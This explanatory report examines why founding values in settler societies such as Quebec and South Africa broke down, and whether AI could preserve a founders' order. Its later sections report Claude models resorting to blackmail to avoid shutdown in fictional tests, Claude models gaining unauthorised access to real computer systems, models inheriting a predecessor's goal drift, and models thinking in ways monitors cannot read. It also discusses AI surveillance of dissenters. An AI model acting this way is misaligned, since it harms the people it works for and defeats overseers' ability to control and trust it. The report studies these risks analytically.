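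A weaker version of Hartz's idea still holds. Who brought an idea seems to have mattered more than how many ideas arrived. The young workers' movement that Quebec's bishops adopted in 1931 had started in Belgium, and the Second Vatican Council met in Rome. Their ideas reached Quebec through the church, so Catholics who would have dismissed the same ideas from a Protestant or a socialist had reason to listen.

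### Why nobody saw it coming

Long-term forces don't explain why an order that looked solid could fall so fast. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, offers an explanation based on what people are willing to say in public. People weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a position against the discomfort of hiding what they think. They mostly ignore the benefits of a new order, because one person's voice hardly affects whether it comes about. When dissent is heavily punished, many people therefore express a view they don't hold, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

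Dissent becomes safer as more people join in, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must dissent first. Take ten teachers at a church school who privately doubt the catechism:

| Year | Thresholds of the ten teachers | Dissenters | Dissenters if the first teacher's threshold falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1960 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 10 |

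In both years everyone keeps quiet, because nobody is willing to go first. A school inspector would see no difference between the two years, although the average threshold has fallen by about one. Suppose the first teacher inherits some money and stops worrying about dismissal. In 1950 she speaks out alone, since the next teacher is waiting for three others. In 1960 a second teacher joins her, which is enough for the third to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken.

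Neither the inheritance nor the doubts, which had been there for years, would adequately explain the school's collapse alone. Kuran argues that growing private discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. Something also has to change what people expect others to do, or how safe it is to oppose the government.

Even well-informed people can miss the danger. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran later applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. He argued in *Now out of Never* that people's silence had made governments they despised look invincible.

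Preference falsification does not usually end in a sudden cascade, though. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations to test Kuran's account of why such cascades are possible but rare. In the simplest version, if ten people will each speak out only after someone else has, they will all stay silent forever, however much they dislike the existing order.

Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* describes how ideas that people cannot express may, over time, disappear from their private thinking too, because nobody hears the arguments for them any more. Hartz thought settlers came to take their founding outlook for granted because they had never brought its rivals with them. Enforced silence could produce the same result in a society where the rivals did arrive. If so, a social order would be most fragile while people still remembered the views they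 were not expressing.

Kuran's theory also suggests why reform from within is so dangerous to a carrier institution. When a priest tells young people that their parents' churchgoing is mere conformity, a parishioner who agrees risks much less by saying so. Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that even very inefficient regimes tend to survive as long as their ruling elites stay united.

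The theory fits Quebec's churchgoing fairly well, because attending Mass is public and neighbours notice who is missing. But most of those who stopped going still believed in God and called themselves Catholic, so they had probably been hiding boredom or resentment of the clergy more often than unbelief.

Kuran's account and Tremblay-Auger's loop between voters and institutions both predict a sudden fall in church attendance, but they differ on what people privately believed beforehand. If Kuran is right, diaries and anonymous surveys from the 1950s should show more dissent than attendance suggested. If Tremblay-Auger is right, private religiosity should have been high until the institutions changed, then fallen along with attendance.

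The idea that a hidden majority came into the open explains the change among white South Africans less well. Hardly any Afrikaners told pollsters in the late 1980s that they would choose majority rule, even though giving a pollster an unpopular answer carries little risk. Some leaders may have hidden their doubts, since the Broederbond circulated its 1986 paper only among its members. For most white voters, however, change was sudden because a few leaders decided to negotiate.

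Historians have long argued over whether the Spanish American juntas swore loyalty to Fernando sincerely or to hide their aim of independence. If the oaths were sincere, as Rodríguez's account implies, few people were hiding republican views in 1810, and opinion must have changed during the crisis.

### Rhodesia's fourteen years

A break can be gradual. Kuran sets aside regime changes that come through long civil wars, in which the underlying conflict becomes visible over time. Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was such a case. In 1965 it had about three million people, about 8 per cent of them white. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), most white Rhodesians resisted even a constitution that would have let Africans hold 15 of the assembly's 65 seats. In November 1965 Ian Smith's white government declared independence without Britain's consent. The next day the United Nations called on other countries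 not to recognise it.

Rhodesia's economy grew by 6 per cent a year between 1965 and 1974 despite British sanctions and, from 1968, broad mandatory United Nations sanctions, according to a study by the British diplomat Robin Renwick that the Cato Institute (1985) cites. Exports more than doubled between 1968 and 1974. Rhodesia had looked very vulnerable to outside pressure because exports, the most important of which was tobacco, made up about 40 per cent of its national income.

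*MNC Decision Making under Sanctions* notes that Rhodesia survived under sanctions for twice as long as South Africa did, although most indicators had suggested the opposite. It attributes much of this to multinational companies, which kept supplying Rhodesia with oil but pulled out of South Africa. Neighbouring South Africa also helped Rhodesia get around the sanctions. Dependence on outside suppliers puts little pressure on a country if even one important supplier refuses to join the sanctions.

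Rhodesia's economy struggled after 1974, mainly because of a growing guerrilla war against two black nationalist movements. Smith did not accept majority rule even in principle until 1976, and his regime ended in 1979. Some scholars argue that sanctions contributed more than this history suggests. The effects of sanctions and the war are hard to separate because a country at war needs more fuel and foreign currency.

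Rhodesia's settlers also broke with the British authority that had made their colony legitimate, and they stayed in power for another fourteen years. So losing an outside authority does not by itself bring down a settler order, at least when the settlers choose to break with it.

Comparing Rhodesia with South Africa suggests that reform inside the carrier institution may affect how an order ends more than whether it ends. Excluded majorities put heavy pressure on both governments. South Africa's leaders gave way while their army was intact, after their main church and the Broederbond had abandoned important parts of the case for apartheid. Smith's party dropped its last obstacles to majority rule only after years of war. But South Africa's leaders had also watched events in Rhodesia, which may have influenced them as much as any theologian did. Rhodesia is also a weaker test of founder lock-in,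 because white settlement began only in 1890.

### Climate and the hold of tradition

Societies may also differ in how firmly they hold to tradition before any of these forces affects them. Giuliano and Nunn propose that tradition is more useful where conditions change little from one generation to the next, because what worked for people's grandparents will probably still work.

In their model, the environment is in one of two states, and each calls for a different action. The right action earns β and the wrong one loses β. Some people pay a cost κ to find out which is right, while traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a probability Δ that a shock redraws the state. Over time, the share of traditionalists settles at

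x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

as long as Δ is below κ/β. Above that, nobody follows tradition. If learning costs half of what the right action earns, a 10 per cent chance of a shock gives a society that is 89 per cent traditionalist. A 40 per cent chance gives one that is 33 per cent traditionalist. Suppose everyone follows an old custom that has just stopped working, and no further shock occurs. The share still following it after *t* generations is x* to the power *t*. The first society needs six generations, or about 120 years, before half its members have switched. In the second, two-thirds switch in the first generation.

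To test this, Giuliano and Nunn used reconstructed temperatures for the years 500 to 1900. They divided the period into seventy 20-year generations, averaged the temperature in each, and measured how much those averages varied in the places where each ethnic group's ancestors had lived. They compared 75 countries using a survey that asked people how important tradition was to them, on a scale from 1 to 6. People valued tradition less in countries where their ancestors' climate had varied more, by about 0.2 points for each standard deviation of variability.

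Three other tests gave similar results. Customs such as cousin marriage and polygamy persisted less in countries where people's ancestors had lived in more variable climates. In the United States, immigrants' children with ancestors from such climates were less likely to marry within their group or speak its language at home. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada were less likely to speak their traditional languages if their ancestors' climate had varied more.

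Some of this evidence is in doubt. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the published descriptions of the individual-level tests with the computer code and counted 26 mistakes. After they corrected the mistakes they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero. Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, replied that their tables were correct and that several of the proposed corrections made no sense, such as dropping everyone in rural America. They reported that their conclusions held under the alternatives, though some estimates for Native American languages weakened considerably when rural residents were excluded. The dispute does not directly affect the comparison of 75 countries, because Bertoli and colleagues examined only the tests that used data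 on individuals.

Even if the finding is right, it cannot explain when Quebec changed. Quebecers had the same ancestors in 1950 as in 1970, and shared most of them with French speakers in Ontario. People in the model also choose only once, at birth, so it cannot represent a Catholic who stops going to Mass at fifty. The model is more useful as a reason to expect trouble when conditions change faster than a carrier institution is used to, because parents' advice then becomes a worse guide.

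Giuliano and Nunn also mention Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, where English Puritans founded a colony in the early seventeenth century. The colonists soon abandoned their traditional values and took up privateering and large-scale slavery. Hartz built much of his theory on the Puritans who went to New England in the same period. If he had started with Providence Island, he might have concluded that founding values rarely outlive the founders.

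### Three cases chosen because they broke

Like Hartz's theory, any explanation of these breaks depends on which societies one looks at. This report covers Quebec, South Africa and Spanish America because they broke from their founding values, so they cannot show how often the same forces fail to cause a break. Suppose reform inside the carrier institution occurred in all three. If it also occurred in nine out of ten settler societies that kept their founding values, its presence would be almost no help in predicting a break. French speakers in other provinces are a partial control for Quebec, and Brazil is one for Spanish America.

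Three cases are also too few to separate six forces. Each force can be present or absent, which makes 64 possible combinations before counting differences in strength or timing. The forces also affect one another. The township revolt drove away investors, and the shortage of investment then made the revolt harder to contain. We therefore can't assume that the banks would have behaved the same way without the revolt.

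Hindsight makes the table even less reliable. Kuran warns that a revolution brings so many hidden conflicts into the open that "almost any writer with a modicum of imagination" can explain it with almost any theory. Anyone who knows that Quebec's churches emptied will find early signs of it in the 1930s. A fairer test would take a long list of settler societies, including those that stayed the same, and mark which forces were present in each, using only documents written before anyone knew the outcome. For Quebec, that might mean stopping in 1955, when the seminaries and convents were still growing and a careful observer could easily have marked most of the forces "absent".

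## Whether AI could stop change from inside a settlement

Three of these six forces work from inside a society: reform in the carrier institution, the turnover of generations and pressure from an excluded majority. Hidden dissent can then make the founders' order end suddenly. All of this happens because that order needs people, and priests can change their minds, children can ignore their teachers and workers can go on strike. In an AI-era settlement, a new community on Earth or in space, AI systems set up by the founders would do most of the governing, work and defence, so the order would need far fewer people. No such settlement exists yet, so the evidence consists of arguments about what AI could do and experiments on models that fall well short of what founders would need.

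### The argument for permanent founders

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that AI could preserve founders' values, and it begins with storage. Writing preserves only part of what its authors thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that arose after they died. Founders with AGI could spend years explaining their values to an AI system, including how they would settle difficult cases, and then store the system so that later generations could ask it new questions.

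Keeping several digital copies also makes it possible to correct errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a given period, and a checker then restores the version most copies share. With three copies, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about 1 in 3,400. With five it is about 1 in 100,000, and with nine about 1 in 80 million. Keeping the copies far apart stops a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

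A perfect copy has no effect while it sits in a vault, so the founders would also need AI systems to do the jobs that keep their order in power. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes an arrangement in which a dominant government trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then builds police and military robots that obey the AGI. The values of the AI systems doing this work might shift as they learn on the job, so the government reloads the original AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

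Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such a regime is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. They are confident that the information could be preserved, and somewhat less confident that AI systems could be made to pursue the founders' goals and keep pursuing them. MacAskill goes further and thinks it "reasonably likely" that events in our lifetimes will have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. One reason is that a regime need not be permanent from the start. If it can hold power for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Seventeen such periods would add up to 1.3 million years. But the regime would need very good odds in every period, because a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one gives only a 42 per cent chance of surviving all seventeen.

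*AGI and Lock-in* also argues that four things that have made past governments unstable could matter much less in future: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. Printing helped Protestantism to spread, for example, but if one group already has overwhelming power, a new technology is unlikely to let its rivals overtake it. Rebellions often succeed because soldiers join in or stand aside, but AI soldiers loyal to the regime would do neither.

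The paper does not claim that its list is complete. The list leaves out loyal insiders who change a social order in the hope of saving it, as Quebec's bishops and the Broederbond did. The paper separately discusses something close to this, the risk that the AI systems' own goals will drift.

### Teachers that cannot lose their faith

Founders could try to build AI teachers and judges without the ambition, boredom or need for approval that change human minds. But an AI official has to keep learning about the world to do its job, and this learning could change its values if they aren't separate from the rest of what it knows. Keeping many copies doesn't solve this problem, because the same argument could persuade all of them, and a majority vote would then confirm the new view.

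To prevent drift, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes resetting AI systems often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and taking hard cases to the original. An original that has learned nothing since the founding cannot have drifted. But it has to learn the facts of a case before it can judge it, and after a few centuries there may be many facts to learn.

Suppose the elders of the invented island had stored an AI elder in 1700, and someone restarts it in 1950 to decide whether a baptised labourer's son may own land. The founders had allowed only church members to own land, at a time when no labourer belonged to the church. The AI elder may say yes if it first hears about the founders' devotion to scripture, but no if it first hears how much they feared losing the island. The paper suggests briefing several copies differently and having them discuss the case. This would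 remove some of the arbitrariness, but if the copies still disagreed, they would have no further instructions from the founders to settle it.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models study a document about their intended values before training them to behave well. Two models that then got identical training could end up with different values, depending on which document they had studied. This suggests that founders can influence later values through their text, but also that a small change to the text could matter a lot. Anthropic has published a founding text of this kind for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so AI systems have already helped to write the text that will shape their successors.

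A regime that feared any change could take the cruder approach of keeping its AI systems away from troublesome arguments, or even halting philosophy and technology altogether, so that no new questions came up. This might well work, but it would put a settlement at a disadvantage against its competitors. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes a similar disadvantage on a small scale in a simulated community of AI agents. The agents gave priority to established norms and took in outsiders cautiously, which held back the growth of their population and production.

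### How well today's models hold their values

Present methods can give a model values that carry over to new situations, but simply showing it good behaviour does not work very well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a dataset about a tenth the size, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate just as much and led to better results on a broader audit.

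Teaching an AI the reasons for its rules may also carry a risk for founders, because the AI might notice when those reasons support a different rule. Quebec's Catholic reformers reasoned in a similar way when they criticised their parents' churchgoing in the name of Catholic faith. These experiments don't show a model doing the same, but they were too short to test it.

The improvements survived a later stage of training, in which the researchers rewarded models for good responses. Kutasov and colleagues still cannot rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm on its own initiative. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, faults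 that founders would also find in human officials.

A settlement would need large numbers of AI systems that kept their values while dealing with one another. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 simulated people with values taken from a worldwide survey, and had them discuss topics such as the retirement age in about 4,000 conversations. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2 to 7 per cent drifted later. The group's overall mix of values was also wrong, and moderate people tended to become more traditional. Instilling values may therefore be harder than keeping them. But the AI models were old or small, and the researchers assigned values through written instructions, which are weaker than training.

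*Inherited Goal Drift* is closer to the problem of succession. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profits in a simulated stock market, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed them to favour low emissions instead. The newer models, all from 2025, kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. The researchers then had them take over from an older model that had already strayed from the goal. Many strayed as well, although they could still see the original instructions, and only GPT-5.1 resisted in all the trading tests.

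Reloading the founders' original AI is supposed to prevent this. But the original would have to read its successors' records to judge what they had done, and in this experiment the record led the models astray.

AI systems may be able to repair one another. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude retrained other models to correct ten kinds of failure, such as deception, and improved their scores on all ten without making them less capable. But someone has to notice a fault before it can be repaired. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that reading what models write may become less reliable for catching misconduct, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic is therefore working on ways to inspect models' internal activity directly. A settlement that could not inspect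 its AI officials this way might not know if their values had changed.

### An end to generations

MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die, and worries that moral progress may work the same way. AI systems don't age, and medicine might one day stop people from ageing too. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. Founders who did die could design successors who shared their values, and the regime would not need to watch a population designed to support it.

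It is not clear how much difference this would make. *AGI and Lock-in* reports that the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also mentions Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Older people can also change their ways, as many of Quebec's churchgoers did after 1965. Founders who lived forever might change their views too, unless they altered their own minds to make doubt impossible, as MacAskill thinks some zealots would.

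Many founders may not want to bind their successors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later change. Founders could instead use AI to protect only the means of change, such as free elections. The electoral system would then be extremely stable, but people could still vote to abandon the founders' religion.

But any later generation could also choose permanence, and that choice would be irreversible. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of making it, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the first hundred would do so.

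### Workers whom nobody needs

South Africa's black workers had power because the economy could not run without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, employers could replace strikers, governments could do without their citizens' taxes, and the security forces would no longer contain people who might refuse an order. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens. Oil states still depend on oil workers, and strikes by Iranian oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the Shah, but AI could remove that dependence too.

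This is probably the strongest argument that AI would protect founders from change. It also suggests that an excluded majority might never form, because founders with AI would have no reason to bring in labourers. Orania avoided relying on outsiders' labour and stayed tiny, but a settlement with AI could avoid relying on it and still grow.

The AI systems themselves might be the exception. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that they could turn out to matter morally, in which case constantly resetting and testing them might be a great wrong. They would then be an excluded majority, but the settlement's founders would have designed them not to strike.

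The same argument gives founders a reason to worry about their own families, because an institution that can do without labourers can also do without the founders' grandchildren. Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose control of their institutions even if each AI system did the task it was given. Founding values might then disappear because nobody who cared about them still had any influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. That criticism is reasonable for the world as a whole, but weaker for a settlement whose AI can already do all the work.

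### Watching for dissent

Founders could assign an AI system to watch each person. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. After ten years at those rates, the same surveillance would cost between $300 and $15,000 per person per year, which a rich settlement could afford.

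Surveillance could stop the sudden cascades that Kuran described. At the church school with ten doubting teachers, an AI system monitoring private conversations might have detected that by 1960 one teacher speaking out would lead the others to speak out too. The school could then have moved that teacher before she spoke.

AI would also show unpopular rulers how little support they had, which earlier rulers did not learn when people kept quiet. Rulers who find out that most people want them gone may lose confidence or start to quarrel. Secret polls showing wide support for the ANC helped persuade South Africa's government to negotiate. But the government cared about the polls partly because it could not run the country without the people polled. Founders who depended only on machines could ignore such polls if their consciences allowed it.

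*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a regime with loyal AI supporters would have little reason to suppress ideas, since the public could not threaten it. Under such a regime, people's beliefs could change completely while the law and institutions stayed as the founders had left them. This would not count as a break, but the founding values would survive only in the law and institutions.

### Quebec in 1960 with AI in the classrooms

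Suppose that in 1960 AI systems loyal to the bishops had run all of Quebec's Catholic schools and hospitals, but everything else had been the same. Quebecers still voted, the legislature still made the laws, and the bishops still answered to Rome.

| What happened in Quebec | What would probably have happened with the AI systems |
|---|---|
| The church ran short of staff as school enrolment almost doubled | No shortage after 1960, because the church could copy its teachers |
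| Youth movements taught young Catholics to look down on their parents' religion from 1931 | Too late to prevent, though AI teachers could argue against it |
| Voters elected Lesage's Liberals in 1960 | The same, because the voters had already left school |
| The Second Vatican Council changed the church's teaching, 1962–65 | The same, but the AI systems would have to decide whether to follow it |
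| The province created an education ministry in 1964 and took over the schools | Faster if the AI systems obeyed the law, much harder if they obeyed only the bishops |
| Many adults stopped going to Mass, 1965–75 | Much the same, perhaps more slowly |
| Younger Quebecers hardly took up churchgoing | Uncertain |

The outcome for the schools depends on whom the AI systems would have obeyed in a dispute. If they had followed provincial law, AI would have made the break faster, because the new ministry could have changed every lesson in Quebec overnight by changing their instructions. The real ministry had to work for years with nuns, brothers and newly hired lay teachers. If the systems had obeyed only the bishops, the government could still have cut off the schools' money and electricity or sent in the police, so the church would also have needed the police on its side to keep its schools.

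The Council's reforms would have been even harder for AI to stop. AI systems built to follow the bishops would have accepted the reforms when the bishops did. Systems built to uphold what the bishops taught in 1960 would have faced a contradiction, because that teaching included obedience to the pope and to church councils. Reloading a copy from 1960 would not have helped, since Catholic teaching at that time gave equally good grounds for accepting the reforms and for resisting them.

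The AI systems' best chance of stopping the change lies in Tremblay-Auger's loop between voters and institutions. If religious schools and hospitals kept most people religious, well-staffed ones might have stopped the decline before it sped up. But most children in Quebec's officially Catholic schools still stayed away from Mass as adults. Perhaps their lay teachers were half-hearted about religion, which AI teachers would not have been. Still, AI teachers would have been competing with parents who had stopped going to church and with a new nationalism that no longer depended on it.

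The most likely result is a Quebec with devout schools and increasingly secular adults, who could have elected a government to take the schools away from the Church. To prevent that, the bishops would have needed AI systems that controlled the police and could overrule the legislature. The bishops had never had that much power, even in Bourget's day, so AI would have created a new order instead of preserving the old one.

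## Whether AI could stop change from outside

Even if AI systems kept a settlement's teachers, children and workers from ending the founders' order, the other three forces could still act on it from outside. New ideas could arrive, outsiders could withhold something the settlement needed, and an authority that supported it could fail. To prevent this, the founders would have to control what came in, supply themselves and defend themselves, all of which are harder for a small community than for a world power.

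### Keeping outside ideas out

Hartz's settlers stopped changing because their opponents stayed at home. Distance would limit visits to Mars, but it would not keep out films or sermons from Earth. Zhu and Haqq-Misra (2025) point out in *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* that a trip there is generally feasible only every 26 months, when the planets are closest. A radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes. Even the much more remote colonies that MacAskill imagines in his essay for Forethought would receive messages from home, because their first machines would build radio telescopes to get instructions.

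AI also makes the kind of isolation Hartz described harder. The French settled Quebec long before Marx wrote, so they could not bring his ideas with them. Settlers who brought a present-day language model would have the ideas of Marx and nearly every other writer their founders disliked, because the model was trained on those writers' work. The founders could train a new model only on approved books, but it would probably be much less capable. Otherwise, they would have to suppress rival ideas that Hartz's settlers never encountered.

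Founders might filter what residents read, much as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests shielding AI systems from troublesome arguments. Suppose 10 million documents reach a settlement each year, and one in 10,000 would undermine its values. A filter that blocks 99.9 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest would let through about one subversive document a year. It would also block about 100,000 harmless ones, including some that doctors and engineers need.

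A settlement that wants to learn from outsiders therefore has to accept some risk. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Seeing how outsiders live can unsettle a society as much as their weapons can. The paper cites Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously "richer and happier". A filter might hide such a difference from ordinary residents, but the leaders who decided what to buy abroad would probably notice it.

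Some contact with outsiders is fairly safe for a settlement's founding values. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026) argue in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* that even rival settlements there would need common distress signals and matching life-support connectors to help each other in an emergency. One of their models is the International Telecommunication Union, which twenty European states founded in 1865 to coordinate their telegraphs. It now has 193 member states, and sharing technical standards has not given them the same politics. Founders might have more to fear from people they trusted, since new ideas reached Quebec and South Africa partly through their own churches.

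### What would still have to be imported

By running mines, farms and factories that a small population could not staff, AI and robots could reduce the kind of dependence that South Africa's loan crisis exposed. MacAskill goes much further, imagining spacecraft carrying an AGI and tiny general-purpose robots that would build an industrial base wherever they landed. A settlement with such machines might need nothing from outside. Until such machines exist, a settlement would probably have to import chips, energy equipment and spare parts, perhaps for decades.

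China's difficulties suggest that these imports are hard to replace. Despite China's enormous manufacturing industry, American limits on chip sales have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Chinese are finding workarounds, but a town of a few thousand people could hardly do better than China unless its robots were far more capable than today's.

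A stockpile of chips would give founders time to start making their own or find another seller. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and no new ones arrived, half would be left after about six and a half years and a quarter after about 13. Founders who could run everything essential on a quarter of their original computing power would therefore have about 13 years, or 27 if only a twentieth failed each year. Rhodesia held out for fourteen years, but it had a friendly neighbour, and the first settlement on Mars would have none.

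SpaceX has tied part of Elon Musk's pay to "a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants" (share prospectus, quoted in Fortune, 2026). The colony's stated purpose, protecting humanity from the fate of the dinosaurs, does not require preserving any particular founding values. Zhu and Haqq-Misra expect early settlements to have several thousand to a hundred thousand people. They call self-sufficiency a daunting task and think independence is conceivable only in the distant future.

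They also warn that reliance on life support and supplies from Earth could create conditions for tyranny. Political scientists disagree about how likely this is. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra report one scholar's view that the first permanent settlements will almost inevitably be authoritarian, because small, isolated groups in constant danger need a single commander. Two others think democracy or rule by technical experts is more likely. Dependence on machines for air would strengthen the people who ran them, but the founders would still depend on outside suppliers for parts.

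### Who could force a settlement to change

MacAskill argues that outsiders would stop disrupting societies if a single power ruled or dominated the world, leaving no rival to interfere. The same would happen under lasting defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. In the past, defences such as castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways around them. But if defenders still had the advantage once there were no important technologies left to invent, they might keep it for good. MacAskill thinks this could happen between star systems, in which case whoever claimed a system first could hold it indefinitely.

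The case for permanence in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI agents, and tries to survive and keep its power for as long as possible. It would have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

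A small settlement does not meet this condition, however loyal its AI systems are, so the paper's argument that an institution could last for millions of years doesn't apply to it. If a dominant institution existed elsewhere, it would have reason to prevent or control independent communities like the settlement. The settlers could then keep their own values only with that institution's permission.

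MacAskill gives small powers a slightly better chance of resisting outside change. In his view, a single country could use AI to lock in its own constitution, and this could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. A settlement might manage that if it were easy enough to defend. On Mars, distance would make an invasion from Earth very difficult, but Zhu and Haqq-Misra point out that a government could impose sanctions, disable satellites or launch cyberattacks. A habitat may also be easy to wreck even if it is hard to capture, since a failure of its air supply could kill everyone inside. Being hard to invade would not protect the settlers from an enemy who only had to threaten their air supply.

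Settlers could seek protection in a treaty. MacAskill suggests that two countries could make a treaty binding by building all their military and police AI systems to obey it, provided each side could inspect the other's systems. This might suit two great powers. But a settlement of ten thousand people would have to persuade a great power to open its whole army to inspection, and it is hard to see what the settlers could offer in return.

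A settlement on Mars would not start out legally independent. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, as Zhu and Haqq-Misra explain, countries keep jurisdiction over the people and equipment they send into space, and must supervise private companies there. SpaceX nonetheless declares in the terms of service for Starlink, its satellite internet business, that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities". The law writer Jeffrey Phaup found this clause in the terms for Starlink's trial service, and the blog disktnk later found it in the regular terms. It leaves disputes to "self-governing principles" that the settlers are to establish when they arrive, so it does not yet commit them to any values. Zhu and Haqq-Misra recommend that governments agree in advance on when they would recognise a settlement's vote for independence, and consider Canada's law on Quebec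 referendums the best model.

Competition could also change a settlement that nobody attacked. In a comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, a reader asks whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would be subject to natural selection. *AGI and Lock-in* offers a partial answer. If AI systems can serve any values equally well, no set of values gives its holders much of an advantage. This is less reassuring for founders whose values rule out useful things, such as new technology or foreign trade. Strong defences might help their settlement survive, but others would outgrow it.

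### Free departure and forbidden departure

People who dislike the founders' order may leave, and their departure could either strengthen the order or weaken it. Suppose 550 of a settlement's 1,000 adults want to repeal its religious laws. If they voted now, they would win. But if a tenth of those remaining leave each year and nobody else does, they lose their majority within two years. After ten years only 192 remain, or 30 per cent of the adults, and the laws are still in place without their supporters having persuaded or punished anyone.

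The settlement has also lost more than a third of its adults. If it needed them, the founders would have to consider relaxing the laws to keep the rest and perhaps attract newcomers, so leaving would work somewhat like voting. The outcome depends mainly on whether the founders lose something they value when a person leaves. A government that needs skilled workers and taxpayers loses a great deal, while founders whose machines do the work lose little and may be glad to see dissenters go.

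AI would therefore make hardening more likely, but not certain, because some founders want people for reasons other than their labour. Musk's award depends on a million inhabitants, so every departure would move him further from earning it, even if robots did all the work. Orania, by contrast, treated exclusiveness as more important than size.

Competition also requires that residents have somewhere else to go and a way to get there. A resident of a new city on Earth might need only a bus ticket and a visa, while a settler on Mars would need a seat on a ship that leaves about every two years. In either place, children could not leave without their parents, so each new generation would grow up in a settlement it had not chosen, even if adults were free to leave.

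If the founders forbid departure, the dissenters stay and the founders no longer have to compete for them. Dissenters who have the vote may eventually change the laws, as in the example. Those without it are in a similar position to an excluded majority, but without the power to strike. The founders would then have to rely on surveillance and force.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution may need to stop people from leaving without permission, because those who left could build a civilisation that later threatened it. A small settlement has less to gain from stopping them, since powerful outsiders already exist. The founders of a settlement on Mars might not need a ban if they controlled the only ships. A government that kept legal authority over the settlers could insist that they be allowed to return, and its control over supplies would make that demand hard to ignore.

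### The AI supplier as a new mother country

A settlement that imports its AI depends on whoever trains it, updates it or can withdraw it. In 2026 both the American and the Chinese governments moved to control who could use their countries' AI. Neither case involved a settlement, so applying them to one is an inference.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which the company considered a minor problem (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier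 AI*, 2026). Its older models kept working. The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls a few days later (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

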